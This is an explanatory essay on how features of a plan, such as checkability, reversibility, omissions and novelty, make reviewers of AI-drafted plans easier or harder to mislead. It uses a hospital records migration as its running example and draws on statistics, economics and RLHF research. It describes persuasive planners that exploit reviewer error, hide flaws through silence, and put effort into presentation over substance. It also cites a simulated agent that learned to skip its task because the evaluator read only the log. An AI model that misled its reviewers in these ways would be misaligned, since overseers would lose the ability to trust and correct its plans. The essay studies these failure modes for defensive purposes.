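# Features of a plan that make reviewers easier or harder to mislead

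## Planners, reviewers and six features of a plan

Many organizations separate writing plans from choosing which one to carry out. Builders bid for a contract or scientists apply for a grant, and a committee that will do none of the work picks among them. AI systems are now used this way too. A language model drafts several ways of doing a job, and a person or another model approves one. The *planner* is the person or AI system that writes the plans and gains when one is approved. The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that scores the plans, or picks one, before the work starts. A reviewer has little to go on except the plan itself, so the plan that looks best wins. It may not be the one that would turn out best, especially if the planner is persuasive.

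Some plans probably leave more room for that difference than others. Six features are the obvious candidates: whether the plan divides into steps a reviewer can check, whether anyone can undo it, how much it leaves unstated, how long it is, how new it is to the reviewer, and whether its consequences fall outside the reviewer's field.

### The open agency model

In February 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed this division of labour as a safer way to use powerful AI. He called it the open agency model and contrasted it with the "unitary agent", a single AI system that forms its plans internally and acts on them. In an open agency, generative models write a variety of proposals, most of which are discarded. Other models criticize the proposals and help to select one. Separate agents then carry it out in increments, on a budget and a schedule, while monitors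 track the results and people revise the plan. Drexler had large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice among plans to humans and uses AI systems to evaluate and explain the plans. He kept this arrangement in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which compares the scheme to how institutions already run big projects.

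One argument for the open agency model is that people may be able to read its plans. An open agency has to write its plan down so that other systems can act on it, whereas a unitary agent's plan may be unreadable inside a network. Drexler adds in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

That advice is sensible, but it only filters out bad explanations. A planner that explains well can get a bad plan through, and a clear plan can still omit the one fact that would make a reviewer reject it. Readers who replied to *the open agency model* on the forum LessWrong raised related points. One argued that a written plan is not enough in any design, because evidence that the plan is not deceptive would also require examining the model's internal activity while it was writing. Another calculated that nobody could read more than about four billion proposals, and that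 picking one out of four billion conveys only 32 bits about what the reviewer wants, while a serious proposal runs to kilobytes. That reader preferred repeated rounds of feedback, which convey more. A reviewer who picks one of two plans conveys a single bit, so nearly everything in the winning plan comes from the planner.

Besides explanation, Drexler wants many critics with opposed aims, and he wants little to depend on any one proposal or evaluation. That helps if the critics really differ. But he also accepts that a single model could fill every role, in which case a critic may well have the same blind spots as the planner.

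### Approval score, actual value and the gap between them

Suppose a hospital has to move the records of 300,000 patients to a new computer system, and its head of IT must choose between two plans. Under the 60-page staged plan, staff move one department at a time over eight months, starting with dermatology. After each move they compare 500 records in the two systems, and they keep the old system running so that a department can go back to it. Under the nine-page switch-over plan, staff move everything in one weekend, using a conversion tool that nobody at the hospital has tried, and switch the old system off on Monday morning. The switch-over plan is cheaper and reads well, but it doesn't mention that the tool drops any allergy that a doctor typed in as free text instead of picking from a menu.

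Write *A* for a plan's *approval score*, meaning how good it looks to the reviewer beforehand, and *V* for its *actual value*, meaning how good the results are if someone carries it out. Both have to be on the same scale. The *approval gap* is the average of the difference over the plans that reviewers choose:

$$\text{approval gap} = \mathbb{E}[A - V \mid \text{chosen}]$$

Suppose the head of IT gives the switch-over plan 85 out of 100 and the staged plan 75, and the true values are 50 and 72. The switch-over plan wins, and this decision contributes a difference of 35 to the average. It is also a *false approval*, the approval of a flawed plan. The gap can miss errors, since a reviewer who always underrates the better of two plans may show no gap on the plans that win. *V* is also usually known only for the winner, because nobody carries out the losing plan for comparison.

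### Why a gap needs no deceit

The consultants who wrote the switch-over plan may not know about the allergies. Their plan can still mislead reviewers if someone keeps the plans that win approval and discards the rest, because when several options are scored imperfectly, the one with the highest score tends to be overrated.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in a setting with no one to mislead. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving school maths problems. Whenever a rewrite scored better on a small fixed test, the loop kept it and logged a gain. The final score on that test exceeded accuracy on held-back questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-back questions,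 only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the instructions they would have replaced.

Selection partly preserves luck in those runs, but it can also preserve a habit that reliably wins approval. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories whose members never cheat, so this example, like the previous one, involves no lying. Laboratories that publish more leave more successors, which copy their methods. Because sloppy methods yield publishable results faster, methods get worse over the generations and the share of false findings rises. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. As evidence from outside the model, the paper uses 44 reviews, from 1960 to 2011, of statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there). Average power for small effects was 24% and had not risen despite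 decades of appeals for improvement. The model shows that selection can make methods worse, but not that it explains why power stayed low. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

Drexler's *Role Architectures* acknowledges that AI systems which produce appealing results encourage people to propagate those systems, "even without intent or planning". A footnote compares them to domesticated crops, a group that includes tobacco as well as corn. A *persuasive planner* therefore need not be scheming. The term covers any planner whose plans have been selected, written or shaped by training to win approval.

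### Random error and error the planner can influence

A reviewer's mistakes come in two sorts, and they call for different remedies:

$$A = V + \varepsilon + b(x)$$

The term *ε* is random error. For example, the head of IT might be tired, misread a cost, and give a different score than they would have on another day. The term *b(x)* is error that depends on *x*, the features of the plan that the planner can set. For example, every head of IT at every hospital might miss the free-text allergies, because none of them prescribes drugs.

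Random error inflates the winner's score. A reviewer can reduce this inflation by averaging several independent scores, as the larger tests did for Hu and Tang, or by scoring the winner again on new items. When Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 items the loop had never used, the average bias in the loop's reported gain disappeared, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A reviewer can also mark high scores down in proportion to how unreliable they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls inflation from random error the easiest case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it.

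None of that reduces *b(x)*. Averaging the ratings of three heads of IT would even out their moods but leave the errors they share. A planner that has learned what IT staff overlook, or has merely kept the templates that got past them, can mislead them the same way on the next contract. A selection process is *exploitable* when a planner can raise approval in this way without raising actual value. The damage should then grow with *selection pressure*, meaning how hard the plans are optimized for approval, for instance by comparing more candidates or training the planner longer. Having few candidates is not a safeguard in itself, because two plans from a planner with years of practice at winning approval may be under more pressure than a thousand random drafts.

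Older measurements reveal little about the deliberate form of this second sort of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when a language model optimizes against a learned score, did not examine deliberate manipulation because the models of the time were too weak for it. It warned that its results might not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

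### The six features

A *checkable step* is a part of a plan that the reviewer can judge right or wrong without carrying out the whole plan. It might matter because a planner will find it hard to mislead a reviewer about a claim that the reviewer can test. The staged plan has a checkable step after every department, when staff compare the 500 records. The switch-over plan includes the claim that the tool converts everything, but no trial run to test it.

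*Reversibility* is whether people can return to the earlier state without too much expense or disruption. It might matter because people can then discover a mistake while there is still time to correct it. Drexler relies heavily on it, asking that people carry out plans in increments and keep them open to revision. Unlike the other features, reversibility mainly limits the harm from a bad choice and need not make the approval score more accurate. It may even make reviewers careless if they think they can always go back. Going back can also be harder than it sounds, since by the third month dermatology will have thousands of entries that exist only in the new system.

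*Unstated context* means the facts and assumptions that a plan depends on but omits, such as the dropped allergies. It might matter because a reviewer cannot check them and may assume that nothing is wrong.

*Length* might matter because reviewers give each part of a long plan less attention, so they are more likely to miss any given error. In the hospital example, however, the safer plan is the long one, and the nine-page plan is short partly because of what it leaves out. Reviewers may also prefer longer plans. The 2022 paper on scaling laws describes a hypothetical learned score that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

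*Novelty* is how far a plan departs from anything the reviewer has seen carried out. It might matter because reviewers judge plans by past cases, and a novel plan has few or none. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) builds a stylized example in which a predictive model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the option it ranks highest delivers nothing. That option lies where data are sparse, so the model's good record elsewhere doesn't show that its prediction there is reliable. The head of IT could likewise have an excellent record with familiar migrations and still have no basis for scoring the unfamiliar tool. This is an analogy from statistics, though, and people, unlike the model in the example, can distrust something because it is strange.

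Finally, *consequences outside the reviewer's field* are effects that someone with other training would have to judge. They might matter because reviewers are unlikely to look for a harm they have never had to think about. For example, a pharmacist would have to judge the effects of a missing allergy, but no pharmacist reads either plan.

### What the task fixes and what the planner chooses

The task determines some of these features. Any plan for moving the records will affect the pharmacy, and if the licence for the old system runs out in June, no plan is reversible after June. But the planner chooses the page count, the tool and whether to mention free text. A planner who wants approval for a weak plan can therefore pick whichever feature is hardest for that particular reviewer to check. A rule against one feature may just move the problem to another. If the hospital caps plans at ten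 pages, planners will probably cut their stated assumptions first.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) presents an economic model of this situation. A designer chooses a proposal's quality and complexity, and someone else tries to learn how good it is before accepting or rejecting it. How much that person learns depends on the subject, on their own abilities, and on things the designer controls, such as length, vague wording and unfamiliar terms.

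In the model, complexity is not a reliable sign of a bad proposal. If the reviewer is inclined to accept, even the designer of a good proposal gains by making it complex, since a closer look could only lead to a mistaken rejection. If the reviewer is inclined to refuse, the designer of a bad proposal gains by making it simple, since the reviewer might misread it and accept. More complexity comes with worse quality when the reviewer badly needs a proposal or designers face little competition, and with better quality when the designer's interests are closer to the reviewer's. A hospital with one bidder and an old system about to lose support therefore has reason to worry about a complex proposal. The model assumes that the reviewer is fully rational and knows the designer's incentives, which may not be true of a busy head of IT.

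### What kinds of evidence exist

There is little direct evidence on these questions. No study has varied all six features while training a planner to win approval. The ideal experiment would have such a planner write plans that differ in one feature at a time, have reviewers score them, and then carry out every plan, including the rejected ones. This is impractical for a task like moving a hospital's records, which no hospital would do forty times.

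The existing evidence is partial. Theoretical results depend on assumptions that may not fit real reviewers. Experiments in which people look for errors in AI plans can isolate a single feature, but the planner usually hasn't been trained to get errors past them. A few studies have rated plans and then carried them out, measuring both *A* and *V*. In one, the scores of AI-written research ideas fell more after execution than those of human-written ideas. These studies are small and weren't designed to vary the features. Studies that train AI planners for approval show the effects of optimization, but mostly on tasks where a computer can calculate the true score. Records of building projects and grants cover real stakes and outcomes, but the features of the plans vary with the task. Large projects need long plans and also fail for reasons unrelated to plan length, so a link between length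 and failure in these records doesn't show that length misled anyone.

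## How error in approval scores affects which plan is chosen

Random error can do a lot of harm even before any planner tries to exploit it. To see how much, suppose a language model drafts *n* plans for moving the hospital's records. Each plan's actual value *V*, measured in standard deviations from the average draft, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The random error *ε* in the head of IT's scores is independent of *V* and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, so the errors vary half as much as the plans do at *s* = 0.5 and twice as much at *s* = 2. For now the planner has no influence over the errors, so *b(x)* is zero and the score is *A* = *V* + *ε*.

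The head of IT picks the highest score. Scores have variance 1 + *s*², so the highest of *n* averages *m*√(1 + *s*²), where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of that score reflects value. Because *V* supplies 1 of the 1 + *s*² units of variance, a plan that scores *A* has an expected value of *A*/(1 + *s*²). It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{chosen}] = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \text{approval gap} = \frac{m\,s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

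| Plans compared | *m* | Value at *s* = 0.5 | Gap at *s* = 0.5 | Value at *s* = 2 | Gap at *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

With 100 drafts and *s* = 2, the winning plan looks 5.6 standard deviations better than average but is only 1.1 better. Error makes up 80% of its apparent advantage, and that share stays the same however many plans the reviewer compares. In this model, more drafts never lower the chosen plan's expected value, but they compensate poorly for an inaccurate reviewer. An accurate reviewer (*s* = 0.5) choosing from ten drafts does better than an inaccurate one (*s* = 2) choosing from a hundred. The inaccurate reviewer would need more than 500 drafts to do as well.

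The model assumes that the reviewer judges every plan equally well, that errors are normally distributed and unrelated to how good a plan is, and that the planner does nothing to influence those errors. Real reviews often violate all of these assumptions.

### The optimizer's curse

People who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*, the name decision analysts use for the effect. In their simplest example, all the options have the same true value, and the highest estimate exceeds it on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the errors with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

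Expected disappointment is smaller when the options really differ in value, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart, they estimated an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. Someone choosing among those three options picks the best one 73% of the time, so a reviewer can pick the best plan most of the time and still overrate the chosen plans by about half a standard deviation on average.

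The result doesn't depend on normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen plan *w* and the plan that is truly best *b*. Then

$$A_w - V_w \;\ge\; A_w - V_b \;\ge\; A_b - V_b$$

The first inequality holds because *b* is at least as good as *w*, and the second because *w* has the highest score. If scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the gap on the left-hand side averages at least zero. If a planner has learned to inflate its scores, they are biased, usually in the direction that makes the gap larger.

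Errors matter for selection when they favour some plans over others. Errors that all the plans share are less of a problem. If the head of IT overestimates the speed of the hospital's network, every plan looks faster and the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of which the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate. The chosen option is overrated 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always match, in which case it on average turns out as good as estimated.

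### Plans that are hard to judge

Suppose that 50 of the 100 drafts use tools the head of IT knows well (*s* = 0.5) and 50 use tools that are new to the hospital (*s* = 2). The two groups are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. If the head of IT picks the draft with the highest raw score, it comes from the unfamiliar group about 99% of the time, because scores in that group are twice as spread out. The winner's expected value is about 1.0, but it would be 2.0 if the head of IT considered only the familiar drafts. If *s* is 1 for the unfamiliar drafts, one of them still wins about four times in five.

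The model represents novelty as a larger *s* because reviewers make larger errors when they have few past cases for comparison. Reviewers give unfamiliar plans the same scores as other plans on average, but the larger errors make unfamiliar plans more common at both the top and the bottom of the list, and only the top affects which plan is chosen.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for hiring and college admissions, where assessors may have more experience with some groups of candidates than with others. Assessors who select by raw score accept a larger share of the group they judge less accurately when they accept fewer than half of all candidates, and a smaller share when they accept more than half.

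This gives a planner a reason to make its plans hard to judge. Suppose a hundred planners have equally good plans on average and all have *s* = 0.5, so each has a 1% chance of winning. If only one of them switches to unfamiliar tools or vaguer wording that raises its *s* to 2, its chance rises to about 11%, though its plans are no better on average. Plans can become harder to judge even if the planner knows none of this, because a firm that keeps reusing its winning templates will tend to end up with ones that are hard to judge.

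### Discounting uncertain scores

A reviewer can correct for the problem by ranking plans on expected value instead of raw score. In the example, this means dividing a familiar plan's score by 1.25 and an unfamiliar plan's score by 5. An unfamiliar plan that scores 5 then has an expected value of 1.0, while a familiar plan that scores 2.5 has an expected value of 2.0. A familiar plan now wins about 99% of the time, the winner's expected value is about 2.0, and the gap disappears. For decisions in general, Smith and Winkler likewise recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, and trusting noisier estimates less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related kind of pessimism to AI systems that generate many answers and return the one a learned scorer rates highest.

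It is hard to know how much to discount scores. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's remedy come from. The right discount depends on the spread of true values as well as on *s*, and novel plans may include more breakthroughs and more disasters than familiar ones. If their true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the reviewer should halve their scores, not divide them by five. The unfamiliar plan that scored 5 is then worth 2.5 and should win, but a blanket penalty on novelty would reject it. A planner can also exploit the discount by making an untried tool sound routine, so that the reviewer applies the wrong *s*.

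Emelianov and colleagues offer a cruder rule for reviewers who can tell the groups apart but don't know how noisy each group's scores are, which is to select the same fraction of each group. This always gives better selections on average than ranking everyone by raw score, at least when there are many candidates and quality is normally distributed. The hospital's shortlist of ten would then have five familiar plans and five unfamiliar ones.

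The rule is less reliable when a second stage reveals the true quality of the shortlisted plans. Equal shares can then do slightly worse than raw ranking if the shortlist is medium-sized. A likely reason is that an uncertain plan is more likely to turn out excellent, and a reviewer who can test it before committing gets that benefit without much of the risk. A hospital that can run trials should therefore be more open to novel plans than one that must decide from written plans alone.

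### Effort spent on looking good

Besides picking a style that is hard to judge, a planner can work directly on raising the score, so the term *b(x)* matters again. Suppose a consultant has ten hours left before the deadline and is paid only for approval. As invented rates, let each hour spent on the plan's substance raise both its value and its score by 0.10, and each hour spent on presentation raise only its score, by 0.15. The consultant then spends all ten hours on presentation. This raises the score by 1.5 and leaves the value unchanged, while ten hours on substance would have raised the value by 1.0.

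Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a client remodelling a house can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the contractor finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, any bonus for punctuality reduces attention to detail to zero. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for outright manipulation of the measure, and mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to students in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

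Honest work on a checkable step is rewarded, because fixing a mistake there improves the plan and also raises its score. Work on effects outside the reviewer's field goes unrewarded. For example, an hour spent on missing allergy information improves the hospital's plan but not the score that the head of IT gives it.

The flat fee is hard to copy when planners compete, because winning the contract acts as a bonus. It also relies on the contractor being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and a firm that earns nothing from losing bids may not be willing. Holmstrom and Milgrom have another result that is easier to use, which is that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to another worker, with weak ones. The hospital could let bidders compete on cost and schedule but pay someone else a fixed fee to list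 what might go wrong.

### Extreme scores and flawed plans

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but they may be more common in reviews. For example, a spreadsheet slip that turns savings of 4 million into 40 million can outweigh everything else in the score. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are more common than under any exponentially falling curve.

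*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average value of plans, or any other options, that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of value and its tail is light enough, the average value keeps rising, without limit if value itself has no limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and value is much less so, the average value falls back to that of an option picked at random. This happens because a very high score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from an excellent plan or a mixture of the two, so the score provides almost no information about the plan's value.

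*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the range between these cases for a reviewer who picks the highest-scoring of *n* plans when value has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen plan's value approaches that limit as *n* grows. With Laplace errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then falls back to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, this fall appeared under the four heaviest-tailed distributions. Under the mildest heavy-tailed distribution, value was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall too. Good results with a small number of candidates therefore don't show that a larger number is safe.

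The highest-scoring plan can be a bad one even without heavy-tailed errors, if the errors depend on how good the plan is. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst options, the top-scoring option can be worse than one picked at random. In one simulation where this happened, the scores still ranked options with 83% accuracy, so a reviewer's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the top-scoring plans.

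Plans could easily have errors of this kind. If the reviewer notices the flaw in a plan, the score is low. If not, the plan may look better than a sound one, because it skips the cost of doing the job properly. Scores for flawed plans would then be lower on average but more spread out. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimated when this starts to matter for right and wrong answers with normally distributed scores. Applied to sound and flawed plans, with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the top flawed score catches up with the top sound score at roughly

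$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{sound}}-\mu_{\text{flawed}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{flawed}}-\sigma_{\text{sound}})^2}\right)$$

Suppose sound plans score one point higher on average than flawed ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for flawed plans is 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven plans. If it is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows that a reviewer may get good results when choosing from a handful of plans and bad results when choosing from a few dozen. The crossover depends on how much more the scores of flawed plans vary than those of sound plans, which few organizations have measured.

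Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which the score is unbiased at every level of value. It is noisy for ordinary options, those within one standard deviation of the average, and exact for all others. Strong selection then picks ordinary options whose scores are too high by chance. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of these options' average value as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, the top of the ordinary range, because a better option needs less upward error to reach the same score. In either case, further selection eventually stops helping.

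Evidence from real scorers suggests that the problem is errors that depend on a response's quality, more than heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They suggest that the decline in quality that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported came from errors that were related to quality. Light tails don't prevent a decline in that case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs an example in which large errors accompany low value and a lighter tail makes value fall faster.

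Failures also seem to be uncommon with ordinary answers. Gui and colleagues tested learned scorers on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question, and found few declines, all in writing code. In a separate test, they gave one scorer the answers to maths problems without the questions. Accuracy was highest with four candidates and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. There was no clear drop when the researchers put a placeholder where the question belonged, so missing information can't have been the whole cause. None of these answers came from a model trained to please the scorer, so the results are weak evidence about a persuasive planner.

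### The value of being able to go back

The economic idea behind reversibility is option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An owner who develops now can't undo it, while an owner who waits can decide later with better information. If *θ* stands for what the owner will learn and *B* for the later benefit of developing or preserving, then

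$$\text{option value} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(B_{\text{develop}}(\theta),\, B_{\text{preserve}}(\theta))\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{develop}}(\theta)],\, \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)]\big)$$

Suppose developing is equally likely to turn out 60 better or 40 worse than preserving. An owner who must decide before knowing the outcome develops, with an expected gain of 10. If the owner can find out first, they develop only in the good case, and the expected gain rises to 30. The option value is the difference between these two gains, which is 20.

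Quasi-option value, the expected gain from what is learned while an irreversible decision is delayed, is never negative. It is zero if the owner learns nothing or is no longer free to act on what they learn. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that if the ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay." Fisher argued that quasi-option value is the same as the option value in the theory of business investment. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this, and divides the business version into the value of new information and a value of postponement that exists even without uncertainty. Only the value of new information depends on whether anyone notices a flaw in the plan.

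For a reviewer the calculation is simple. Suppose 20% of approved plans are flawed and a flaw costs 100. If nobody can reverse the plan, the expected loss is 20. Now suppose that staff notice 90% of flaws in time and undo them at a cost of 5. The expected loss falls to

$$0.2 \times (0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100) = 2.9$$

If the planner's flaws are hard to notice and staff catch only 30% of them, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 100) = 14.3. Being able to go back is worth 17.1 when staff catch 90% of flaws and 5.7 when they catch 30%. If the irreversible plan were 10 cheaper, the hospital should pay extra for the reversible one at the 90% rate but not at the 30% rate. If staff catch 90% of flaws but so late that going back costs 60 instead of 5, the expected loss rises to 12.8.

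A detection rate taken from past projects is likely to be too high, because review removes the plans whose flaws are easiest to see. Suppose half of all flawed plans have obvious flaws, of which staff would catch 95% after the work starts, and half have hidden flaws, of which they would catch 30%. Staff would then catch 62.5% overall. But if the reviewer first rejects 90% of the plans with obvious flaws and 10% of those with hidden ones, 90% of the flawed plans that get through have hidden flaws, and staff will catch only 36.5%. A persuasive planner makes this worse, because what fooled the reviewer may also fool the people watching the results, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's problem nothing hides the information from the landowner.

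Reviewers may also be less strict when they know a plan can be reversed. With 30% detection, each flawed plan causes an average loss of 71.5, so the hospital loses all it gained from reversibility if easier approval raises the share of flawed plans from 20% to 28%. If 90% of flaws are detected and each detected flaw causes a loss of 5, the average loss per flawed plan is 14.5. The hospital's average loss would then stay below the original 20 even if every plan it approved were flawed.

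## What a plan leaves unsaid and what lies outside the reviewer's field

The switch-over plan doesn't mention that its conversion tool drops free-text allergies. In theory, this omission need not mislead anyone. A head of IT who knows that bidders could report how their tools handle free text can conclude from the omission that this tool handles it badly.

### When silence implies bad news

Milgrom works this out in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false claims. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

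Suppose every bidder has run an audited trial of its tool, and the result makes its plan worth 100, 80, 70, 60 or 50, each equally likely. If no bidder published its result, the head of IT would value each plan at the average, 72. Bidders with 100 or 80 would gain by publishing. Once they do, a plan with no published result is worth 60 on average, so bidders with 70 publish too. The average for the remaining plans then falls to 55, so bidders with 60 publish. Only bidders with 50 have nothing to gain by publishing, and the head of IT can work out their result from their silence.

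The general proof is short. A planner who knows the facts *x* and submits the report *r(x)* could have disclosed everything instead, so the report must do at least as well as full disclosure:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x$$

If the reviewer correctly anticipates what planners leave out, both sides have the same average over all *x*, which is the average value of a plan. The two sides must therefore be equal for every *x*, so the planner conceals nothing that matters to the decision.

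This result depends on strong assumptions. The reviewer has to know that the fact exists, that the planner has it and that the planner could prove it. In effect, Milgrom's buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The reviewer also has to understand the fact. A plan may truthfully say "The tool converts all coded allergy entries", but a head of IT who has never prescribed a drug may not realize what that excludes.

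Disclosure can also be incomplete because the reviewer has too little time to read everything. When Milgrom's buyer can take in only *k* pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the *k* most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled, but learns less than he would from seeing all the data. If the hospital limits each bidder to five test results out of twenty, it should expect the best five, and it won't learn whether the other fifteen are mediocre or disastrous. This is an argument against strict page limits, at least for test results.

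### When the planner may not know

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its earnings. One is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

The same uncertainty protects the consultants. Let *p* be the chance that the tool has a serious flaw and *q* the chance that the planner knows whether it does. A planner who knows that the tool is sound reports this. A planner who knows about a flaw stays silent, and so does one who knows nothing. All flawed plans are then silent, along with the sound plans whose planners don't know that they are sound, so

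$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p}{1 - q(1-p)}$$

When flawed and sound tools are equally common, this simplifies to 1/(2 − *q*).

| Chance that the planner knows (*q*) | Chance of a flaw given silence, if half of tools are flawed | Chance of a flaw given silence, if a tenth are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% |

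Silence about a rare flaw is weak evidence of it unless the planner almost certainly knows whether the flaw exists. If a tenth of tools are flawed and there is a 10% chance that the planner doesn't know whether theirs is, the probability of a flaw given silence is about a half. It would be 100% if the planner were certain to know. A planner who knows about a flaw therefore gains by seeming not to have checked. The hospital can prevent this by requiring every bidder to run its tool on the same 500 records and report what was lost, because a bidder who leaves out a required result can't credibly claim not to know it.

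To require that test, however, someone at the hospital has to think of free text. A head of IT who has never heard of the problem has no *p* or *q* to work with and infers nothing from its omission, because every plan omits almost everything. Unstated context is therefore more dangerous when a tool is new. After several migrations with a familiar tool, the head of IT has a list of things that usually go wrong and will notice if a plan skips one, but there is no such list for an untried tool. Being prompted to write down a plan's assumptions might help the head of IT build one. A rival bidder might also raise the question, for example by explaining in the staged plan how it will handle free text, but only if the rival has met the problem before.

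People tend to infer too little from silence, even when they know that someone may be withholding information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

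In the example with five possible trial results, if the head of IT values every plan that omits its result at 72, bidders with results of 70, 60 or 50 will leave them out. Those plans are worth 60 on average, so the approval gap on them is 12 points. Feedback may correct this error less well than it did in the laboratory, because the consultants learn within weeks whether a plan won, while the hospital may take months to discover the missing allergies and may never connect them with what the plan omitted.

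### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Trusting silence too much and distrusting it too much both cause problems. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine both errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything the system does, but in the paper's model they see only part of it and fill in the rest from their beliefs. Training then maximizes how good the behaviour looks to them (*A*) rather than how good it is (*V*).

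Suppose training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't. The average of *A* − *V* must then be higher for the trained system than for the best one. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of two problems must occur, assuming that what evaluators see depends only on what happened and not on chance. In *deceptive inflation*, evaluators overrate the trained system more than the best one. In *overjustification*, they underrate it less, because it sacrifices results to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

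They also ran small simulations. In one, an agent had to install software while an evaluator read only the log, which by default recorded errors but not successes. When the evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent learned to print long logs that the evaluator would have preferred not to see. The best choice in both cases was to install the software with the default log. A head of IT who assumes that every omission hides a problem should likewise expect long plans full of reassurance, from people who could have spent that time improving the plans.

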